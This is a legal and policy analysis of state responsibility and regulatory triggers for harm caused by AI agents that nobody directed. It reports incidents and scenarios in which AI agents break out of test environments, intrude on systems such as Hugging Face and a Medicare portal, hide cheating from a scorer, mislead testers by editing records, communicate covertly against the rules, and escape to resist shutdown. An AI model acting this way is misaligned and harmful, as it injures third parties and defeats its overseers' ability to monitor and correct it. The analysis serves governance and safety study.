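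The division can do harm during an incident, because people must act before they know the cause. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. Responders can follow this rule without first deciding whether they are dealing with a criminal, a misaligned model or a faulty setting. It would probably have stopped the test run behind the June alarm. Victims need a similar rule. Hugging Face's security software connected the early signs of the attack but rated the alert too low to wake the on-call team.

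An incident report could follow the same principle. Once the evidence is good enough, the report could record who acted, but leave the reason blank until somebody has investigated it.

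## Can states be held to account for harm by AI agents that nobody directed?

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, got into the Australian government's Medicare data portal. If the intrusion had shut down part of the health system, Australia might have wanted an answer from the US government as well as from OpenAI.

International law offers two ways to hold a state responsible. Under attribution, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own, such as that of its ministries and armed forces. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures against serious harm to others arising from its territory or control, so a state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm it didn't cause. Neither usually depends on intent, so both look more promising than criminal law for harm that nobody directed.

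### When a ministry runs the AI agent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of attribution in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments mostly treat them as a statement of binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official role is attributable to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

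Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI agent to forecast river traffic and forbids it to enter other people's systems. The agent breaks into the neighbouring country's water authority to read its gauges and knocks out the flood warnings in the process. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) would treat this as an easy case, because a state organ's conduct is the state's "irrespective of what executed the individual action".

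Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that the articles assume a state acts through human beings, so harm that doesn't originate in any person's act or omission can't make the state responsible. Boutin can usually find a relevant human act at an earlier stage. For air-defence systems that fire automatically once switched on, it is the decision to deploy the system and the limits people set for it. The same can apply if an operator formally approves each of a system's recommendations but has no real chance to assess them. Only a hypothetical system far beyond human control might break the link between the harm and human conduct. Even then, Boutin says, lawyers could argue that the system was an agent of the state, although this would imply that software can have legal personality.

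Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) objects that Boutin relies on causation, which the Commission said was not the basis of state responsibility. It also says that Boutin absolves the state in the hypothetical case. That criticism seems unfair given the alternative Boutin offers. Other scholars disagree about whether an AI system could be a state "organ" or "entity". Jaemin Lee thinks it could, while Magdalena Pacholska accepts that this would be new law.

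The ministry would probably lose under either theory. If the AI agent is a tool, the ban on entering other systems was just a setting that failed, and officials chose to run the tool. If it is legally an agent of the state, Article 7 makes the state responsible even though the agent disobeyed.

Britain came fairly close to being a test case in July 2026. AISI is part of the British government, so the 19 unsanctioned actions that its AI agents took against real people and organisations were probably attributable to the United Kingdom. It is much less clear that they breached an international obligation. The institute found no real-world harm from them, and governments disagree about whether merely entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that it sees no specific rule against doing so. Intervening in another state's affairs is banned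 only if it involves coercion, which would be hard to find in a hacking exercise that went wrong.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Attribution is also fairly straightforward for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Verfassungsblog, a UN group of government experts stressed in 2022 that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act involving such weapons. The main dispute is whether existing rules on warfare are enough.

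In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties instead gave an expert group until 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support binding rules or are open to negotiating them. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject a few weeks before the meeting.

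A treaty would matter a great deal in war but would cover little of the harm discussed here. Armies choose to field weapons, but the AI agents behind the 2026 intrusions were taking tests or doing research.

### When a company runs it

Private conduct counts as a state's own under Article 8 if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a demanding standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, organised and equipped rebels, chosen some of their targets and helped plan operations. The Court held that this support didn't make the rebels' abuses American conduct, because the United States had no "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

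Undirected harm by a company's AI agent fails this test almost by definition. OpenAI didn't direct its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the American government certainly didn't. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is right for nearly all agents run by companies, but it is too broad because it also covers agents run by a ministry.

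The victim also has to find out who ran the AI agent. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical attribution, which traces the operation, from political attribution, in which a government names a culprit, and from legal attribution. Only legal attribution can establish that a state did wrong. Hugging Face had trouble with technical attribution, even though the company responsible was willing to help.

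### Due diligence, from warships to servers

Lawyers usually trace due diligence between states to the *Alabama* Claims arbitration of 1872. The tribunal held Britain liable for failing to use due diligence to stop people on its territory from supplying warships to the Confederacy in the American Civil War.

That harm was deliberate, but a later case applied similar reasoning to harm that nobody wanted. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another country. It awarded damages and ordered controls on the smelter. (Canada had agreed in advance to pay for proven damage, so the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests.)

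The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 did involve a culprit, but the ICJ couldn't establish who it was. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Because Albania kept a close watch on the strait, the Court found that it must have known about the minelaying and should have warned the ships. The Court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. It wouldn't presume knowledge just because the mines were in Albanian waters, but it let Britain prove knowledge by inference.

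In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills that would pollute a shared river. The ICJ said a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them against private operators with some vigilance. It found no proof that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution, but held that Uruguay should have notified Argentina before authorising the mills. The Court added that states must carry out an environmental assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border.

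The clearest general statement of a state's duty to prevent cross-border harm is in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). These are separate from the articles on attribution and cover activities that international law allows. Under them, the state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. It must also require prior authorisation, assess the risk and notify the states likely to be affected. The risks covered include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm.

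The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied the duty on a much larger scale. According to a University of Auckland analysis, states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent harm as far as possible, and the standard for the climate is "stringent". Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes that the duty includes regulating private companies. A state's obligations also depend on its capabilities. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and no court has said that AI requires the same stringent standard.

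Taken together, these sources support a test with three parts:

1. The state knew of a risk of serious harm, or should have known.
2. It had the capacity to do something about it.
3. It failed to take the measures that were reasonable for a state in its position.

This test doesn't require a wrongdoer. The smelter's owners were trying to refine metal, and the fumes were a by-product. Canada would have had much the same duty if the smelter had released poison on purpose, though it might have had to act faster.

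It is less certain that the duty applies to computers. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity does through its "physical consequences", which is a serious limit for AI, according to Verfassungsblog. The Commission aimed to exclude harm from matters such as monetary policy. A hospital that can't treat patients is surely closer to a chemical leak than to a currency devaluation, but stolen files probably fall outside the articles.

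The *Corfu Channel* rule has no such limit, but states disagree about whether it binds them online. In 2015, government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts to be carried out from their territory using computers. France and Germany regard the duty as binding in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established it there. Just Security's article says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care over AI agents, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

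Even on the stricter view, Australia would have struggled to win a case over the June intrusion. President Trump's order of 2 June shows that the US government knew people could use AI agents to break into computers. But the intrusions that nobody had ordered weren't yet public and, as far as the public record shows, OpenAI had told the government little that would have helped to predict them. After the disclosures of July and August, the United States could no longer claim not to know of the risk. A case over a similar intrusion in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on what the government had done in the meantime.

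### A tool that becomes a threat actor

Security researchers have begun to plan for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run a whole hacking campaign for weeks without supervision. To qualify, a system must roughly match what ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to $1 million. Early in 2026, the researchers suggested 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems might be feasible. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents worked together, suggests that some of the necessary abilities arrived sooner.

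The researchers treat such a system first as a tool for governments, criminals and companies. If its operators lose control, they treat it as a threat actor in its own right, which might rent or steal computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown. Attribution works fairly well when a government uses the system as a tool, but it gets much harder after a loss of control.

In one of their scenarios, a prototype escapes from its test environment in 2029 while American intelligence agencies are testing it. Months later, an unknown attacker starts breaking into cloud companies. Western researchers blame China until Chinese companies report attacks too. The agencies recognise their own system but can't tell the public.

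A lawyer for the victims could argue that building and testing the prototype was state conduct, and that the later attacks followed from it. The American government could reply that it never deployed the system against anyone, and that the system was no longer carrying out any state function after months on its own. Due diligence would give the victims a better case. In *Corfu Channel*, the court faulted Albania for keeping quiet about a danger it knew of, and these agencies would be doing the same. A quick warning might also stop another government from retaliating against China.

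### One hospital, three states

Suppose a company in state A releases an AI agent whose task is to keep a scientific archive online as cheaply as possible. The agent rents servers in state B. To save money, it also takes over badly protected computers, including some at a hospital in state C. The hospital's systems slow down and fail, doctors can't open scans, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals for two days. Nobody at the company wanted this or knew about it.

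The attack isn't attributable to any of the three states, because a private company ran the AI agent and no government directed it. If A's science ministry had been running the archive, the case would be like that of the transport ministry and the flood warnings. As it is, a state could be responsible only for failing to exercise due diligence.

| State | Before the attack | Once C raises the alarm |
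|---|---|---|
| A, home of the company | Should have rules on testing, containment and reporting, and enforce them | Should make the company stop the AI agent and share what it knows |
| B, home of the servers | Should be able to receive warnings and order a server offline | Should switch the servers off quickly and preserve the logs |
| C, home of the hospital | Should take reasonable steps to protect its own patients | Should pass on the evidence that A and B need to act |

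A is the easiest state to hold responsible. After the events of 2026, it could hardly claim that nobody knew AI agents might break into computers to finish a harmless task. According to Verfassungsblog, a state would at least have to show that it had some regulation in place. If A had none, C would have a good case. If A had required serious tests, and the company had passed them and hidden nothing, A would probably have done enough. *Pulp Mills* suggests a middle case, in which A has good rules but never checks whether anyone follows them.

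B had no particular reason to suspect this company before the attack, and few lawyers think a state must monitor every server on its territory. Once C calls, B knows about the danger, so it no longer matters that the AI agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. B would have to switch off the same machines whatever the cause.

B may lack the capacity to respond quickly. It may be a small country with cheap electricity, a huge data centre and two officials who deal with computer crime. The law would expect less of B than of a rich country, so the hospital might be down for longer. Even an official who acts reasonably by ordinary standards and answers the next morning may be too late, because an AI agent could have moved to another country overnight.

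C has few ways to enforce any of this. It could take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but only against a state that had broken the law. It might also disable the servers in B and plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger and no other way to avert it. If C disabled the wrong servers, it could owe B compensation.

If A and B both took reasonable care, neither owes anything, and the hospital has to pursue the company in a foreign court. The Commission knew about this gap. A background paper in the United Nations legal library quotes the lawyer Robert Rosenstock's point that state responsibility doesn't cover harm from lawful acts "conducted with due care". In 2006 the Commission therefore added non-binding principles on prompt compensation, under which the operator should be liable without proof of fault.

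States have accepted strict liability for themselves in one field, space. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state was. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million towards the clean-up. The researchers who study autonomous hacking suggest that governments consider strict liability between states for high-risk operations. This would cover an escaped intelligence tool but not the archive company.

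For companies, Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear power, where strict liability, insurance and state-backed funds can pay victims without a long argument about fault. Tran doubts that governments will agree on a worldwide version while they compete over AI. A nuclear accident has one plant and one operator, but the hospital might have trouble showing which company's AI agent had taken over its computers.

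### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council faced a similar problem when private suppliers could work from whichever country had the weakest rules. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and provisions. Private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying goods and know-how for such weapons. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member whether or not it has joined the treaties.

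The resolution imposes three main duties on states. They must not support non-State actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using these weapons, or helping others to do so. They must also account for related materials, secure them, and control their borders and exports. A committee of the Council collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. The committee's current mandate runs until 2032.

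More than 180 countries have reported to the committee at least once, and many have passed laws they previously lacked. But the reports are governments' own accounts of what they have done, and the committee can't punish a country that does nothing. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws but doesn't define "effective", so each government judges its own.

The resolution's legitimacy was also disputed. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the five permanent members debated an American draft for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public. Critics thought a council of 15 governments, five with vetoes and nuclear weapons, shouldn't be legislating for everyone else.

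### Could an AI agent be an "entity"?

A note in the resolution, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An AI agent isn't an individual, but it might be an entity in the everyday sense of the word, and an escaped one wouldn't be acting under any state's authority.

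The word "entity" in the resolution probably doesn't cover AI agents. UN sanctions lists use it for companies, charities and armed groups, all of which consist of people. The resolution also requires states to prohibit certain conduct by non-State actors, and a legislature can't usefully prohibit software from doing something, because software can't be fined or imprisoned.

If an AI agent isn't an entity, the duty to legislate covers the company that uses it. At the vaccine company whose AI agent aimed to make a more dangerous virus, the managers and the firm are non-State actors. But the national laws that carry out the duty usually require knowledge, and the managers didn't know about the agent's plan. The duty to secure materials is more useful. A state must protect dangerous materials and control their export regardless of who might take them, so a locked freezer and an export check should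 stop an AI agent's attempt to get them as well as a terrorist's.

Counting AI agents as entities might make things worse. It would add little to the duty to secure materials, and it would let the company argue that another actor engaged in the prohibited conduct.

Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution doesn't account for intangible, dual-use AI. This is mostly right, but the resolution's definition of "related materials" does include technology on a state's own control list that could be used to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A state that listed a model for designing pathogens would therefore bring it under the resolution. The resolution still wouldn't help the hospital, because an attack on its computers involves no such weapon.

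### A resolution like it for AI

Some writers would build on this precedent. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) considers how Resolution 1540 might develop to deal with AI. A more ambitious version would be a separate resolution requiring every state to regulate powerful AI agents, secure the models behind them and report to a committee. Its main attraction is that it would bind B. A treaty binds only the states that join, and a careless company can move its servers to a state that hasn't joined.

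The objection about legitimacy would be stronger than in 2004. The United States and China have the leading AI companies and a veto each, so they could write rules that suited those companies and block any finding that they had broken them. The Council has also been cautious so far. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement on AI by four countries that allowed for future work without claiming to govern the subject. The General Assembly, where every country has a vote, has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but it can't impose duties on states the way the Council can.

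Many governments needed help to write laws on weapons materials, and far more lack staff who could assess an AI agent. A duty that most countries can't carry out would create a lot of paperwork but do little to improve safety. It might also let richer countries blame a poor one for hosting servers that their own companies had rented.

Standards are an even harder problem. Officials broadly know what it means to secure plutonium, but there is no comparable agreement on how much testing makes an AI agent safe enough to release, so "appropriate effective" measures could mean almost anything. A resolution modelled too closely on the 2004 text would also fail to cover the archive company, because it would be aimed at terrorists and smugglers.

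A much narrower resolution might avoid some of these difficulties. It could require each state to keep an official on call at all hours, to have the legal power to take a server offline within a fixed time, and to warn other countries about escaped AI agents. The UN already keeps a directory of national contacts for serious computer incidents. Poor countries could meet these duties with modest help, and states would not have to agree on when a model is safe or whether a person had intended the attack. But the United States and China would have to accept a deadline for switching off servers on their own territory at another country's request.

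## Should controls be triggered by human intent or by what an AI system can do?

A state that accepts a duty to prevent harm by AI agents still has to decide which systems to regulate, and at what point. A control's trigger is the fact that brings it into operation. In most older regimes, the trigger is a person's purpose or knowledge. Rules on AI also use capability (what a system can do), propensity (how it tends to behave) and deployment (what access it has and how closely people supervise it).

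The example of a locksmith shows how capability, propensity, deployment and intent differ. Any good locksmith has the capability to open most front doors in town, but very few have a propensity to open them uninvited. Deployment is whether the locksmith is at the door with the tools, and intent is what the customer wants.

| Trigger | Deciding fact | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or identity | Who the user is and what they want | The US letter of 26 June 2026, which let "trusted partners" use Claude Mythos 5 while the ban on other foreign users stayed in place |
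| Capability | What the system can do, or how much computing went into it | The EU AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Propensity | What the system tends to do | The duty in California's SB 53 to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Deployment | The system's permissions, autonomy and reach | The EU AI Act's requirement that human oversight of high-risk systems match their autonomy and context |

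### Which rules mention loss of control?

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The agent in the bus-journey example, which a software firm sold for office research, probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The high-risk duties have also been delayed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

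The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice that explains them deals much better with undirected harm. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow it should also consider a model's propensities, including "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have) and collusion with other AI systems. OpenAI's AI agents showed both when they attacked Hugging Face.

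SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Scott Wiener, describes its main requirements as published safety protocols, reports of critical incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, which is misuse, but also a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. California has therefore written into law Paul Ohm's suggestion to the Senate of substituting a human for the AI agent.

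The reporting duty is much narrower than that definition. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify as deception, since the AI agents were trying to hide their cheating from a scorer, but it would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 refers to deception of the developer, whereas in the British tests, Mythos 5 misled people who worked for AISI by editing its earlier activity to look harmless.

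Congress has considered a different definition of a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, part of which became the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition was broader than the states' because it didn't require actual harm, but narrower because it left out models that deceive their developers.

Developers' safety frameworks began with misuse too. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that the company's scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of "high-stakes human misuse". The policy already contained commitments about harm that starts with the model itself, but these were to apply later. By August 2026, Anthropic's regular risk report discussed misalignment before any other danger.

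### The case for checking the user

Some questions are dangerous only when certain people ask them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask this before an exam. Someone trying to make a virus that evades the immune system might also ask it, after breaking the project into routine technical questions. A filter that checks only the text has to refuse both or answer both.

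Wybitul would have a classifier sort a model's answers into categories, such as advanced virology, and release the sensitive ones only to users with the right credentials. Everyday questions would need no check. For high-risk subjects, a third party would confirm that the user belonged to a recognised institution. Wybitul accepts that this would reduce privacy, make access unequal and wrongly block some users. But independently checked credentials are harder to fake than a story typed into a chat window, and checking them spares legitimate users most of the inconvenience of a general ban. It also places the burden on whoever would be to blame if the model were misused.

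However, such a check does almost nothing to prevent undirected harm and can even make things worse. The virologist whose AI agent grew new variants overnight would pass it, and might then get a model with fewer safeguards, because developers usually rely on trust in vetted customers instead of filters. Mythos 5 was built for vetted partners on this principle.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its screening catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 90 malicious users and 9,999 others, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users meant any harm. If reviewing each flagged user costs $50, the developer spends about $504,000, or about $5,600 for every malicious user it catches.

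Now suppose that harmless users' AI agents cause one undirected harm in every 100,000 sessions. Ten million sessions bring 100 such harms, and the screening doesn't touch them, because there is nothing wrong with the users. (If the developer banned everybody it had wrongly flagged, it would prevent about one of the 100 by luck.)

A capability trigger would cover these harms, but it would also take up every user's time. Suppose the model has passed a threshold for hacking ability, so the developer makes every user approve the AI agent's plan before it acts. This takes 30 seconds a session and prevents 80 of the 100 undirected harms. It doesn't stop malicious users, who simply approve the plan. Over ten million sessions, the approvals take about 83,000 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $2.5 million, or $31,250 for each harm prevented. That would be cheap to prevent an intrusion like the one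 at Hugging Face, but far too expensive to prevent someone losing their place in a gym queue.

The example treats all harms as equal, which favours the capability trigger. If one of the ten malicious users the screening missed released a dangerous virus, the other harms would hardly matter. On the other hand, a steady 90% catch rate may be too optimistic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The company then revised its assessment of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

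### Capability tests with a person in them

Applying a capability trigger doesn't require knowing anyone's intent. Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can count the operations in a training run and estimate the total before the run begins. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Compute thresholds also don't account for safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so any compute threshold treats them alike, whatever safeguards each has.

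Dangerous-capability tests are more direct, but many of them measure how much a model helps a person. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

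The trial offers some reassurance about what novices could do with the models of 2025, but the models may still have helped. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also provides very little evidence about AI agents. The novices had to do the pipetting themselves, a skill that a model can describe but can't supply, whereas robots did the handling in the vaccine project. The trial doesn't show that an AI agent with robots would succeed where the novices failed, but it gives no reason to rule that out.

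In other tests, the model works without a person. These include the capture-the-flag exercises in which most of the 2026 intrusions happened. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but would have needed harder tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from tasks alone.

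Once models do well on every available test, deciding whether they have crossed a threshold becomes a matter of judgement. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, models were already doing well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A rule that takes effect at such a threshold therefore needs somebody other than the developer to decide when a model has crossed it.

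Capability tests can themselves be dangerous, as Hugging Face discovered. A law that required more of them without regulating how companies run them might cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Permission before release

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would let the government block a model it considers too dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December.

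Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

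It matters whether controls cover internal deployment or only external deployment. OpenAI attributes most of the trouble at Hugging Face to a research model it had never released, so approval before release would have come too late. Even the SAFE AI Act might not have covered the attack in time, because it happened during a test, and an evaluator has to test a model before deciding whether a company may deploy it.

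The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing undirected harm explicitly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Its sponsors clearly had the summer's incidents in mind. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or escapes human control, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The bill would also require incident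 reports and the preservation of forensic records.

Like other capability triggers, licensing delays every user of a strong model, including a hospital looking for security flaws in its own network. It also depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier plan for tests before release, says that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also argues that, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That argument supports the SAFE AI Act's approach. But although the bill's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a test written today may be useless by then.

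### Can anyone measure a tendency?

A system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is the most relevant trigger for controls on harm that no human intends. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold by using the instructions and software of its public products. The models were no less capable, so a capability threshold would have put both versions in the same category, although one was far more dangerous to strangers.

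But a tendency, unlike a model's size, varies with the conditions under which it is measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' activity, carried out after it found its fourth incident. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is less than one incident per hundred million records, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Much of the gap comes from the conditions, since most of Anthropic's records involved no chance to attack anybody. A law that set a maximum rate would have to specify the test conditions, and developers would then train their models to do well under them.

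Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved the model or only taught it to pass. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" companies' safety claims is premature, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to check.

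The best illustration is Anthropic's own assessment, which in August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has to account for misalignment that nobody has detected. It argues that a severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", based on four claims about experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the current models' training, and the results of their alignment tests. None of the four claims is stronger than "unlikely", and two are only "somewhat unlikely".

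Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if a single error wouldn't undermine them all. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If so, earlier models might have recognised them too, which would weaken the evidence from experience as well as the current results. Anthropic also acknowledges that propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

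METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

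METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If the conclusion is right, the reassurance rests on the model's limited capability and will fade as models improve. It also applies only to catastrophes, since Mythos 5 was already quite capable of breaking into a company.

A propensity trigger can still work after the event, because responding to a model that has just broken out of a test doesn't require a theory of its tendencies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention further cases among OpenAI's AI agents, including some that used an old wiki to communicate against the rules and others that attacked a software repository. A rule that suspended the test after any such event, as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule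 does for activity that staff can't explain, would use observed behaviour without predicting it. The drawback is that such a rule takes effect only after someone has suffered, or at least noticed, a first incident.

### What the AI agent is allowed to touch

Deployment is the easiest of the four for a company to control, because it decides what access to give. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, want regulators to track how much decision authority a system has, how far it works without supervision, and who answers for the results, instead of assigning it a fixed category. For example, light controls may be enough for a bank's fraud-detection software that runs unsupervised but only flags payments for a person to examine. If the bank lets the software refuse payments itself, it needs stronger controls, even though its capability hasn't changed.

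They also describe points at which the nature of supervision changes. One is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, which seems to have happened in the later rounds of the Ginkgo project. Another is when the behaviour of a group of systems matters more than that of any single system. Vaid's cheating experiments are a good reason to take this second point seriously.

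This approach has two difficulties. The first, which Engin and Hand acknowledge, is that rules that keep adjusting leave companies unsure what the law requires. The second is that an AI agent's permissions on paper may not match its real reach, and they become a less reliable guide as the agent gets better at hacking. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, and a regulator who read the settings would have considered them well contained, but they got out because they were good at finding flaws.

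### Combining the triggers

That last point suggests how controls could take both capability and deployment into account. A test of hacking ability can determine how strong the containment has to be without having to determine whether anyone may use the model. A weak model could run behind ordinary permissions, while a strong one would need barriers that engineers had tested against something equally strong, and a person's approval before it entered any system outside its task.

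Suppose only 5% of sessions give the AI agent a way to reach outside computers, and 90% of the undirected harms happen in those sessions. The developer could then limit the approval step to those sessions, which would be less of a burden than requiring it for everyone.

| Control (invented figures) | Cost | Harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the users | $504,000 | 90, all from malicious users, if each would have caused one | $5,600 |
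| Approval step in every session | $2.5 million | 80 undirected | $31,250 |
| Approval step only where the AI agent can reach outside systems | $125,000 | 72 undirected | $1,740 |

The third control costs by far the least per harm prevented, but it depends on knowing which sessions can reach outside systems. If the AI agents can break out of the other 95% of sessions, the saving is smaller than it appears. The third control also replaces only the second. The developer would still want to screen users, because a user who wants the crime to happen would approve the action.

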